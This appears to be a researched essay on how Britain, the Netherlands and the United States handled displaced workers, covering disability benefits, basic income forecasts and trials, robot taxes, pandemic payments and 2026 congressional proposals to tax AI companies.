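Some people who lost their jobs were too young for early retirement or worked for firms that didn't offer it. Many of them went onto disability benefits. Displaced workers in the United States did the same, but in much smaller numbers relative to the population.

Unemployed people in Britain with a plausible medical case had good reason to claim invalidity benefit, which the country had introduced in 1971 for people unable to work for more than six months. A doctor's certificate was normally enough to claim it. Unemployment benefit ran out after a year, and after that a man with savings or a working wife might get nothing. Invalidity benefit lasted until pension age and ignored savings. It was also tax-free and higher, with a basic weekly rate of £46.90 in 1990, against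 £37.35 for unemployment benefit.

About 700,000 people of working age in Britain received benefits for long-term sickness in 1979. By the mid-1990s about 2.6 million did, although the nation's health had not worsened enough to explain the rise. Richard Disney and Steven Webb concluded in 1991 that high unemployment accounted for much of the growth in the 1980s.

Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University found the clearest case in the coalfields, where they traced what had happened to men between the 1981 and 1991 censuses. Recorded unemployment had hardly risen despite the loss of so many pits, because the largest change was a rise in the number of men who described themselves as permanently sick.

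Beatty and Fothergill then estimated how many claimants across Britain were hidden unemployed, people who would probably have had jobs under full employment. They took the claimant rate in prosperous parts of southern England as a benchmark, adjusted it for the worse health of old industrial areas, and counted the claimants above that level. In 2007 they put the figure at about a million, well over a third of all claimants. The estimate depends on how much they allowed for ill health in the north, and it does not mean that a million people were cheating. Mining damages lungs and backs, and whether a man could work depended partly on which jobs were left, as in the United States.

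### Disability insurance in the Netherlands

The Dutch scheme was even more generous. From 1967 it paid disabled employees up to 80 percent of their last wage until they were 65, whether or not they had been hurt at work. A worker needed to be only 15 percent disabled to get a partial payment. The law also let assessors count a partly disabled person's poor chances of finding suitable work towards the disability, and they usually awarded the full benefit.

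The Dutch government had expected perhaps 200,000 people to receive disability benefits. About 650,000 did in 1980 and nearly 900,000 in 1990, when there was roughly one recipient for every eight people in the labour force. That year the prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, said that the Netherlands was sick and promised to resign if the number of recipients reached a million.

Dutch economists' estimates of hidden unemployment in the disability scheme vary widely. Some from the 1980s were as high as half of recipients. Wolter Hassink, Jan van Ours and Geert Ridder studied firms around 1990 and attributed only about 10 percent of new cases to employers shedding surplus staff. Pierre Koning and Daniel van Vuuren, who studied the 1990s, put hidden unemployment at about a quarter. The lowest estimate counts only people whose jobs were cut, while the others include people who might have found work if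 more had been available. If the share was a quarter, the scheme included more than 200,000 hidden unemployed people in 1990, when about 350,000 people were registered as unemployed.

In the Netherlands, employers, unions and the state all had reasons to move surplus workers onto disability insurance. An employer needed official permission to dismiss staff but could send an older worker to the insurance doctor. The worker got a secure income, the union avoided a fight, and the government could report lower unemployment. Boards of employers and unions ran the insurance in each industry, and firms paid the same contribution however many of their staff claimed. A parliamentary inquiry in 1993 concluded that the boards had knowingly used the scheme to get rid of surplus workers.

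### A guaranteed income that nobody announced

For a steelworker of 55, the Dutch benefit came close to what Jenkins and Sherman had asked for. It was well above half his old wage, lasted for the rest of his working life and did not require him to look for a job. No party had campaigned to pay men to stop working because their industry had gone, and no parliament had voted for it. The British Poor Law of around 1600 was an earlier precedent. Vickers and Ziebarth point out that it was meant for bad harvests but ended up supporting people displaced by the Industrial Revolution.

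The disability schemes worked politically because they did not look like a guaranteed income. Nixon's 1969 plan had failed partly because it offered money to people who could work. These schemes also paid people who could work, but a doctor had certified each of them as sick, and almost everyone accepts that sick people deserve help. The schemes reduced the pressure for bolder measures by moving angry unemployed men onto pensions. But they did nothing for healthy young people who had never had a job, and like the American scheme, they discouraged people from going back to work.

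In December 1988 an almost unanimous French National Assembly created an open income guarantee, the *revenu minimum d'insertion*. It brought the income of a single person over 25 up to about 2,000 francs a month, well under half the minimum wage. Recipients had to sign a contract to take steps towards work or social integration. Politicians from every party were worried about people whose unemployment benefits had run out after years without a job. This was the closest any of the three countries came to the forecast that mass unemployment would bring a guaranteed income, although it took about ten years and excluded most of the young. Britain and the Netherlands already had means-tested assistance with no time limit, so their governments had less reason to pass anything new.

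### How governments cut the schemes back

The Dutch were the first to cut disability benefits, lowering them from 80 to 70 percent of the old wage in 1985. In 1987 they told assessors to stop treating poor job prospects as disability, but claims kept rising. In 1993, after one of the largest demonstrations in Dutch history had failed to stop the plan, parliament shortened the period of full benefit for younger claimants and ordered new examinations of existing recipients. Later laws made employers pay for sick leave and then for part of the disability benefits of their own staff. The number of recipients still came close to a million in 2002, and fell only after a stricter scheme replaced the old insurance for new claimants in 2006.

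In 1995 Britain replaced invalidity benefit with incapacity benefit, which was taxable and required claimants to show that they could not do any work, rather than just their usual work. This reduced the number of new claimants, but the total stayed at about 2.5 million for more than a decade because few existing claimants left the benefit for a job.

Lex Borghans, Anne Gielen and Erzo Luttmer studied people whose disability benefits were cut in the Dutch reform of 1993. The stricter rules applied to claimants below a certain age, so the economists could compare people just under the limit with people just over it. For every euro of disability benefit that the younger group lost, they earned on average 62 cents more and drew 30 cents more from other programmes. Many of them could therefore work, at least in the late 1990s, when Dutch employers were short of staff. In 1984, with 800,000 people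 on the unemployment register, the same cuts would probably have moved most of the affected claimants from one benefit to another.

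## Basic income and robot taxes, 2013 to 2022

European governments spent the 1990s and 2000s trying to move people off disability benefits and back into work, and few people then feared that machines would take all the jobs. The fear returned in September 2013, when the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning specialist, estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk from computers. Within three years, technology executives were predicting that automation would lead governments to pay everyone a basic income.

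### What the 47 percent measured

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 0.7. They used a US government database describing 702 occupations, employing about 138 million people. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and marked each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They then trained a statistical model to relate those marks to nine scores from the database, such as how much finger dexterity, originality or negotiation a job requires, and used it to give every occupation a probability of automation.

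To check the method, the researchers trained the model on half of the 70 occupations and found that it predicted their own labels for the other half well. This shows that their judgements were consistent with one another, but not that they were right about what machines would do.

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent was an estimate of what machines might be able to do, but many readers took it for a forecast of unemployment. They wrote that machines could take over the high-risk jobs in "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, which depends on wages, the price of machines and the law. They also avoided predicting legislation and ignored any new jobs.

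Later researchers got much lower figures by looking at individual jobs, because people with the same job title do different things, some of them hard to automate. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability, for example, but only about a quarter of them work without teamwork or face-to-face contact. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, allowed for such differences and found that machines could do 9 percent of jobs across 21 countries. The figure for the United States was also 9 percent, according to OnLabor's *New OECD Study Finds Lower Job Threat from Robots*. Two years later other OECD researchers estimated 14 percent, or more than 66 million workers in 32 countries, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

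The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) reports that employment grew in every country studied between 2012 and 2019, partly because economies were recovering from the financial crisis. It grew by 6 percent in the half of occupations that the OECD had rated at higher risk of automation and by 18 percent in the other half. The researchers had therefore ranked the occupations fairly well, but the ranking did not predict total employment. About three quarters of less educated workers were in the riskier half in 2012, but their employment rate did not drop, mainly because the number of less educated workers fell along with the demand for them.

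A 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics article examined the American occupations that writers on automation most often named as doomed, and found little sign that job losses in them had sped up. Writers had also exaggerated some numbers. They often counted about 3 million truck drivers as vulnerable, although only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers and other vehicles that rarely leave town.

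In 2013, Frey and Osborne rated software engineers, journalists and art directors as low risk. They returned to the subject in 2023, by which time chatbots could write essays and computer code. *Generative AI and the Future of Work* conceded that those ratings needed another look, and described the 47 percent as the share of jobs "exposed" to the technology of 2013, a weaker claim than "at high risk".

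### Forecasts of a basic income

In *Basic Income* (2016), published that January, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that he was "fairly confident" the United States would one day have some form of basic income, as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created "massive new wealth". That November Elon Musk told an interviewer that there was "a pretty good chance" of a universal basic income because of automation, and that he was "not sure what else one would do", as Morris (2016) reported in Fortune.

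Musk and Altman were making conditional forecasts. Musk suggested that a country would have no alternative to a basic income, although Congress had found plenty in the 1970s. Altman explained how a country could afford one, but neither man explained who would vote for it.

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, believed that Donald Trump had won in 2016 because machines had eliminated millions of factory jobs in states such as Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania. He expected driverless trucks to come next. "We have five to 10 years before truckers lose their jobs," he said in a New York Times profile of February 2018, reprinted by WRAL TechWire. He imagined former truckers blocking the highways with their own vehicles. Like the signers of the Triple Revolution memorandum, he thought that disorder would force the government to act, and that the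 country would do better to act before then.

His remedy was a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every American aged 18 to 64. In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), he called a basic income "inevitable" and explained how he would pay for it. The gross cost was about $2 trillion a year. People already receiving benefits could keep them or take the dividend instead, which he thought would save $500 billion. A value-added tax of 10 percent would raise up to $800 billion. That left

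2,000 − 500 − 800 = $700 billion,

or about a third of the cost, to come from faster growth and lower spending on things like prisons and emergency rooms.

Yang also said that only young mothers and teenagers had worked less in income experiments. This understated the results from the 1970s, when husbands and wives generally worked less too. The evidence better supported his doubts about retraining.

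Others doubted that a basic income was politically feasible. Robert Greenstein, who ran a research group that defends anti-poverty programmes, wrote in 2017 that there were "formidable political obstacles" to giving cash to working-age people without jobs. Hillary Clinton had considered a basic income for her 2016 platform and decided it was "exciting but not realistic".

### The Swiss vote

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. Supporters of a basic income did so in 2013, and the country voted on 5 June 2016. The amendment did not set an amount or say where the money would come from, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *“Unconditional basic income” popular initiative*. The organisers suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children. The government estimated the gross cost at about 208 billion francs a year,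 roughly a third of GDP. It expected most of this to be covered by existing benefits and a levy on earnings, which the basic income would replace franc for franc. About 25 billion would have to come from new taxes or spending cuts. The government and parliament both opposed the amendment, mainly because they expected fewer people to work.

Campaigners for the Swiss basic income amendment often talked about automation, and some marched through Zurich dressed as robots. Voters rejected it by 76.9 percent to 23.1. A quarter of voters in the canton of Zurich supported it, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Votation no 601* (2016), and the highest support listed for any German-speaking canton was 36 percent, in the city of Basel.

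*Analyse de la votation fédérale du 5 juin 2016* (Colombo, De Rocchi and colleagues, 2016) is based on a telephone survey of 1,513 eligible voters. The basic income amendment was supported by 56 percent of Green voters and 39 percent of Social Democrats, whose party had recommended a no. Income and occupation made no difference, so people with insecure, low-paid jobs were no keener than anyone else. Yes voters mostly talked about social justice, inequality and the balance between work and private life. No voters worried about the cost and the incentive to work, the same two objections that American senators had raised in 1970.

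Registered unemployment in Switzerland was a little above 3 percent that year. The vote therefore shows only that voters in a rich country with low unemployment would not adopt a basic income as insurance against future job losses to machines.

### Robot taxes

A second proposal was to tax the machines. Governments raise much of their money from income tax and social contributions on wages, and they lose that money when a machine does the work. Bill Gates said in February 2017 that if a robot replaces a worker who earns $50,000, the government should tax the robot at a similar level to the worker. Under his proposal, the tax would pay for care workers and teachers and slow automation a little.

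The European Parliament had voted on the idea the day before, 16 February 2017. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Socialist, had drafted a resolution on the law of robotics. It suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could tax them and charge social contributions. It also called on member states to consider a general basic income seriously. The Parliament removed both ideas and passed the rest, which was mostly about safety and liability, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. Delvaux blamed the centre-right and liberal groups for ignoring the possible effect on jobs.

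The resolution would have had no legal force anyway. The Parliament cannot propose laws, and EU tax measures need every member state's agreement. The members rejected even a request for a study of the subject, at a time when euro area unemployment was still above 9 percent.

That August newspapers around the world described a cut in South Korea's tax credit for automation equipment as the first robot tax. The credit let companies subtract between 3 and 7 percent of what they spent on the equipment from their tax bill, with higher rates for smaller companies. It was about to expire, and the government extended it but lowered the rates by up to two percentage points. A large company that bought a machine for 100 million won would get 1 million back instead of 3 million, which raised the net price of the machine by about 2 percent. South Korea already had more industrial robots per factory worker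 than any other country. It had 631 for every 10,000 workers in 2016 and 1,012 in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, proposed a robot tax in September 2019 while running for president. It would have required large companies to pay five years of payroll taxes upfront for each worker they replaced with machines and did not find a new job for. De Blasio left the race later that month.

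Economists mostly disliked robot taxes. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, asked why anyone would single out robots when airline kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also replace labour. It is hard to write a legal definition that covers machines that take jobs but not those that help people do them, and the taxes on AI use proposed in 2026 face the same problem. A robot tax also makes a country poorer by discouraging investment that would raise output. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles argued for a temporary robot tax. In their model, the tax is worthwhile while workers who trained for routine jobs and can't switch are still working, because it supports their wages, and it should fall to zero as they retire. This would protect much the same people as the dockworkers' contracts did, but the whole public would pay for it through slightly higher prices.

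### Yang's result

Yang outlasted several senators and governors in the race. He averaged about 4 percent in polls, both nationally and in New Hampshire, and won no national delegates in Iowa (Alcindor, 2020, *Andrew Yang drops out of 2020 presidential race*). He finished sixth there with 1 percent of the state delegates (UPI, 2020). That share understates his support. About 5 percent of those attending had chosen him first, but Iowa's rules eliminated candidates with less than 15 percent support at a local meeting. In New Hampshire, which voted on 11 February, he received 8,312 votes, or 2.8 percent (Akashic, *New Hampshire*). He withdrew that night and said that basic income was "not going anywhere", meaning that the idea would last.

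Yang's result in the 2020 Democratic primaries is weak evidence of how Americans would vote if machines had taken millions of jobs. Unemployment was 3.5 percent, and most Democrats were choosing the candidate they thought most likely to beat Trump. The period in which Yang predicted truckers would lose their jobs has not quite ended. The country still had about 2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, and driverless trucks began hauling freight commercially in Texas in 2025.

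### Trials in Finland and the United States

Finland ran the first national trial of basic income. From January 2017 to December 2018 its benefits agency, Kela, paid €560 a month, tax-free, to 2,000 people aged 25 to 58. Kela chose them at random from people receiving basic unemployment benefit, and they could not refuse. The payment was about the same as the benefit after tax, but people kept it if they found a job. Kela compared the recipients with about 173,000 others on the same benefit.

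The basic income made no measurable difference to employment in the first year, although Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen calculated that it greatly increased the reward for work, cutting the amount people lost by taking a full-time job by 23 percentage points of their new earnings. Between November 2017 and October 2018, recipients worked an average of 78 days, six more than the comparison group. But the government had tightened the rules for unemployment benefit at the start of 2018, which affected the comparison group more, so nobody can say how much of the difference the basic income caused. Recipients also reported less stress and more satisfaction with their lives, although fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

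The largest American trial came out of a 2016 essay in which Altman asked whether people with a basic income would "sit around and play video games" or create new things. He wanted to pay people for five years. By May he had hired a research director, Elizabeth Rhodes, and announced a pilot in Oakland, California (Altman 2016, *Moving Forward on Basic Income*). The main study, by an organisation now called OpenResearch, began in November 2020 and lasted three years. It covered 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois with household incomes below three times the poverty line. The researchers gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and $50 a month to the rest.

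Eva Vivalt, Rhodes and three colleagues published the results on work in July 2024. People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and 2 percentage points fewer of them were working or looking for work. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,500 lower, a drop of about 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. Their partners also worked fewer hours. Most of the extra time went on leisure, and recipients did not find better jobs. They spent about $310 more a month, mainly on food, rent and transport, and gave more to friends and relatives. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second.

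These effects on work are modest and similar to those of the 1970s, though the study covered young adults on low incomes in years when jobs were plentiful. Neither trial shows what would happen if everyone received the money and taxes, prices and wages changed as a result. A trial also leaves no one worse off, whereas Swiss voters named the cost as their main objection.

Good trial results also do not ensure that a legislature will act. Finland's government refused Kela's request in early 2018 for money to extend the trial to people with jobs, well before the trial had produced any findings. Ontario, Canada, began paying about 4,000 people a basic income in 2017. A newly elected Conservative government cancelled the trial the next year, although the party had said during the campaign that it would let the trial finish. In the United States, dozens of cities paid small groups of poor residents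 after 2019, mostly with charitable or pandemic money. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota responded by banning such schemes. The trials give governments a rough idea of what a basic income would achieve, but most governments in this period did not want to introduce one.

### The pandemic

Five weeks after Yang withdrew, covid closed much of the American economy. Employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020, and unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to 14.8 percent in April, the highest since the Depression.

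On 16 March 2020 Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, proposed sending every adult $1,000. Nine days later the Senate passed a much larger bill by 96 votes to 0, and Trump signed it on 27 March, two weeks after declaring a national emergency. It gave most adults $1,200 and families another $500 for each child, with smaller amounts for single people earning more than $75,000. Unemployed people got an extra $600 a week on top of their state's benefit, and the self-employed and drivers for companies like Uber could claim unemployment benefits for the first time. Congress later passed two more rounds of payments.

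| Signed | Senate vote | Payment per adult | Weekly addition to unemployment benefit | Addition ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 96–0 | $1,200 | $600 | July 2020 |
| December 2020 | 92–6 | $600 | $300 | March 2021, then extended |
| March 2021 | 50–49 | $1,400 | $300 | September 2021 |

The first payments reached bank accounts in mid-April. By early June the IRS had sent out about 159 million, worth $267 billion, and the three rounds eventually totaled more than $800 billion. About three quarters of unemployed workers could get more from benefits than they had earned at work, according to Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra. Americans' total after-tax income rose in April 2020, even though employers cut 20 million jobs that month.

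For families with children, Congress went further in March 2021. It raised the child tax credit for that year from $2,000 to $3,000 a child, or $3,600 for children under six, and made the full amount available to parents with no earnings. Half of the credit was paid monthly from July to December. This was a guaranteed income for families, which Nixon had proposed and the Senate had rejected. Parents with no earnings and two school-age children were eligible for $6,000, worth about half of Nixon's $1,600 after inflation, though couples earning up to $150,000 also qualified for the full amount.

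Child poverty fell from between 12 and 13 percent in 2019 to 9.7 percent in 2020 and 5.2 percent in 2021, the lowest rate on record, then rose to 12.4 percent in 2022. These figures use the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which counts tax credits and stimulus payments. The official poverty rate, which leaves them out, rose in 2020.

European governments relied more on protecting jobs. Britain paid 80 percent of the wages of staff whose employers had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month, and the scheme covered 11.7 million jobs in total. Germany used short-time work, a form of work sharing in which the state replaces part of employees' lost pay, and nearly 6 million people were on it in April 2020. The United States also lent about $800 billion to small businesses and forgave most of the loans, on condition that the firms kept paying their staff.

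### Why the payments came quickly and did not last

Americans waited almost six years after the crash of 1929 for a federal law on unemployment insurance. In 2020 Congress could use existing systems, since the tax authorities had most people's bank details and the states had unemployment offices. Congress would have preferred to replace a set share of each person's wage, but many states' old computers could not do the calculation, so it chose a flat $600, roughly the gap between the average wage and the average benefit. Very poor people who did not file tax returns often had to apply for their stimulus payment, and many jobless people waited weeks while the state offices caught up.

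People lost work at the same time and for the same obvious reason, and the government had told them to stay at home. For a few months hardly anyone asked whether an unemployed waiter deserved help or ought to be looking for a job, the question over which Nixon's plan had failed. The political obstacles Greenstein described were real, but they depended on why people were not working. Borrowing was also cheap, and a Republican president was running for re-election.

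Supporters described each measure as relief until people could go back to work, so each had an end date and would lapse unless a majority voted to extend it. The $600 supplement lapsed in July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10 percent, because Republicans thought it was keeping people at home and the two parties could not agree on a smaller sum. About half the states, nearly all with Republican governors, ended the later $300 supplement early, in the summer of 2021. Kyle Coombs and colleagues compared unemployed people in those states with unemployed people in states that kept it, and found that for every eight workers who lost benefits, only one additional person had found a job by early August.

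By December 2021 unemployment had fallen to 3.9 percent, employers were complaining that they could not find workers, and inflation had reached 7 percent. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that government support had added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of the year, which gave opponents of further payments a strong argument. Democrats wanted to extend the larger child credit, but with only 50 senators they needed every vote. Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused on 19 December, four days after the last monthly payment went out. He cited the cost and inflation, and he also wanted the credit to go only to parents who worked.

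Researchers had not found that the monthly payments made parents stop working, but the payments lasted only six months. Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and colleagues predicted that a permanent credit would lead 1.5 million parents to leave their jobs, because they would keep the credit without working. In January 2024 the House passed a smaller expansion by 357 to 70, but it stalled in the Senate. Congress raised the maximum credit to $2,200 a child in 2025, but parents with no earnings still receive nothing.

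## Generative AI: forecasts, bills and laws since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while many American employers were still short of staff. Forecasters in the 2010s had worried mostly about factory workers and truck drivers. The new programs could write prose and computer code, so office workers now seemed most at risk. Some of the most prominent warnings came from the heads of the companies selling the programs.

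### What the company leaders expect

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast in May 2025. He told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), from Senator Sanders's office, repeated the figures that October. The forecast, which runs to May 2030, covered unemployment but not the political response. In the same interview, Amodei suggested that perhaps 3 percent of the money companies earn from AI models go to the government for redistribution, but he did not predict that Congress would adopt the idea.

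Amodei came closer to a political forecast in a January 2026 essay, which argued that "extreme levels of inequality" would justify heavier taxes. He told billionaires that if they did not support a good version, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob", according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Like the signers of the Triple Revolution memorandum, Amodei expects public anger to force politicians to act, but he adds that they may respond with bad policy. Something similar has already happened in the United States, where voters in towns that lost factories to imports got tariffs, which few economists would have chosen to help them.

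Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has moved from proposals towards cautious forecasts. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) he proposed a yearly tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies and privately held land, with the proceeds shared equally among all adults. He thought this might give each adult $13,500 a year within a decade. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but also that the world would get rich so quickly that governments could consider ideas they never could before. "We probably won't adopt a new social contract all at once," he wrote, but he thought gradual changes would add up to something large over a few decades. In late May 2026 he told a bank's conference that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely.

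Elon Musk told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in November 2023 that a time would come when nobody needed a job, and that people would then have a "universal high income". This was a forecast, in which abundance would produce the income. He has since proposed "universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government". A bill published by Senator Sanders's office quotes those words with approval. Musk has not explained which politicians would vote for the cheques. For several months in early 2025, he led a Trump administration drive to cut federal spending.

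All three men sell AI, so they know more than most people about what is coming but also have a reason to exaggerate its power. Politicians now use their forecasts as evidence. Representative Greg Casar's office cited Amodei's forecast when Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a tax on AI companies in August 2026. Sanders's staff reached their figure of nearly 100 million lost jobs partly by asking ChatGPT how easily machines could do the tasks in each occupation, so the figure has the same limits as the 47 percent estimate from 2013.

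### Researchers who expect too little help

Casselman (2026), in *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*, reported that many economists disagree about whether AI will cause widespread job losses but agree that the federal safety net is not ready for them. Unemployment insurance probably would not cover many of the people most at risk, and nobody has updated the retraining programmes for this kind of job loss. This judgement about the present system becomes a forecast only if we also assume that Congress will not improve the system in a crisis, and in 2020 Congress improved it within weeks.

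A few writers predict that governments would fail to respond. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states educate and protect their people partly because they need workers and taxpayers. If machines supplied the work and the tax revenue, rulers would have less reason to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about companies and culture as well as states. On this view, more automation makes a generous response less likely, the opposite of what the 1960s forecasters assumed.

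### The labour market in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen slightly, but the rate was well below the levels Amodei had forecast eighteen months earlier.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 206,000 a month in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of 7.4 million displaced workers between 2023 and 2025. The two counts use different methods, but they suggest that AI accounts for only 2 or 3 percent of displacement, if companies give the true reason. The bank also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though few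 of those jobs will suit laid-off office workers such as copywriters.

Companies may not give the true reason for layoffs. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, said in Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* in 2025 that employers had avoided blaming AI because they feared a public backlash, but that executives might become more willing to mention it as they tried to justify their spending on the technology. The count of layoffs attributed to AI is therefore too low when employers avoid mentioning it, and could become too high if executives use it to justify that spending.

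Layoff figures also miss the effect of AI on jobs if companies use it mainly to avoid hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records for millions of American workers to compare different ages and occupations within the same company in the same month, so that a company's general troubles would affect both sides of the comparison. It found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to the least exposed occupations. Older workers in the most exposed occupations kept their jobs. The decline was largest where people used AI to do a task outright, and much smaller or absent where they used it as an assistant.

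Sceptics note that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, both of which would also have hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson's team found a similar pattern after leaving out technology companies, which weakens the objection without removing it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records for 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and found almost no effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only a little faster than it had when the internet spread. The data in all these studies end in 2024 or 2025, before the more capable AI agents of 2026.

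Unemployment among young college graduates averaged 5.5 percent over a year, according to New York Federal Reserve figures cited by Common Dreams. Apart from the pandemic, that was the highest sustained level since the aftermath of the 2008 recession. The evidence therefore fits a small group being displaced, mostly people early in their careers. The general unemployment that the bigger forecasts assume had not arrived by the end of 2026.

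### The bills before Congress

In a February survey cited by PYMNTS, about 63 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Republicans were almost as likely to say so as everyone else. A smaller share, 27 percent, told Gallup in August 2026 that technology could soon make their own job obsolete, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

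Members of Congress have responded with the proposals below. None has become law, and any that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Measure | Main sponsors | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley (Republican), Warner (Democrat) | Introduced November 2025 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Banks (Republican), Hassan (Democrat) | Introduced December 2025; subcommittee hearing July 2026 |
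| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Sanders (independent) | Introduced June 2026 |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Casar (Democrat) | Introduced 6 August 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Kelly (Democrat) | Introduced 24 September 2026 |
| Federal job guarantee resolution | Pressley (Democrat) | Reintroduced; could not create a programme by itself |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Wyden (Democrat) | Draft released 23 October 2026 |

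### Taxing AI to pay for work

Casar's bill would tax large AI companies and spend the money on public jobs. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, a company would pay the larger of 2 percent of the value of the tokens it sells (the small units of data that AI models process) and 3 percent of its revenue from AI services. A business that runs a model anyone can download, and uses it to cut its workforce costs, would pay the tax itself. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would increase as unemployment rises above that level.

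The U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would create a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department to give states, cities, tribes, unions and nonprofit organisations money to hire people. The workers would build housing, modernise infrastructure, and look after children and the elderly.

The sums would be small at first. If AI companies sold $200 billion of taxable services in a year, a 3 percent tax would raise $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each. If unemployment then rose from 4 to 5 percent, about 1.7 million more people would be out of work, and hiring them all would cost $102 billion, which would require a 51 percent tax. A lower rate might be enough if AI had caused the unemployment, because AI companies would presumably be selling far more. But the rate would rise in any recession, including one caused by a bank failure or a war.

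*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Representative Casar's office, also presents the tax as a way to offset the tax break that companies get when they automate a job. This argument has some merit, because an employer pays 7.65 percent in payroll tax on most wages, or $4,590 a year for someone earning $60,000, and pays nothing similar on software. But if the company replaced that worker with $10,000 of AI services, a 3 percent tax would recover only $300, so at its initial rates the bill would barely change an employer's decision.

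Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed three new taxes on the largest technology companies: one on digital advertising, one on AI use, measured by the data a model generates, and one on the "excess profits" of AI firms. The government would start an AI Horizon Fund with $30 billion, which the taxes would repay over time. The fund would support small businesses and pay people to do service work that leads to jobs relying on human judgement and physical presence. It would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's old wage for 26 weeks.

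The last provision would probably make the most difference. Arizona, Kelly's state, paid at most $320 a week in 2025. Under the provision, an Arizonan who had earned $1,000 a week would get $750. States would need better computer systems than the ones that made such a formula unworkable in 2020, and an early start would give them time to replace those systems.

Kelly had suggested in 2025 that the top AI companies contribute to such a fund, according to ESG Dive. His office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists endorsements from the Teamsters, the American Federation of Teachers, a former president of Microsoft and several senior Democratic officials. But the bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it.

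Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of every AI company whose yearly sales exceed $200 million. The companies would hand over the shares as a tax that they pay only once. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to taxpayers and spend money on health, education and housing. There is a working model in Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. The size of the dividend would depend on what the companies are worth. If the government's half were worth $1 trillion and the fund paid out 4 percent a year, splitting the full $40 billion among about 270 million adults would give each $148 a year. The dividend would be a universal payment, but too small to live on unless AI profits grew enormously.

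Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts wants a job guarantee that would pay at least $25 an hour for locally run jobs, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). A full-time worker would earn about $52,000 a year, more than many private employers pay, so the programme would also attract people who already have jobs. Supporters welcome this because it would force private employers to raise wages, but it would also make the programme's cost hard to predict. Pressley's proposal is a House resolution, which would only state the House's opinion, and Congress would still have to write and fund a law.

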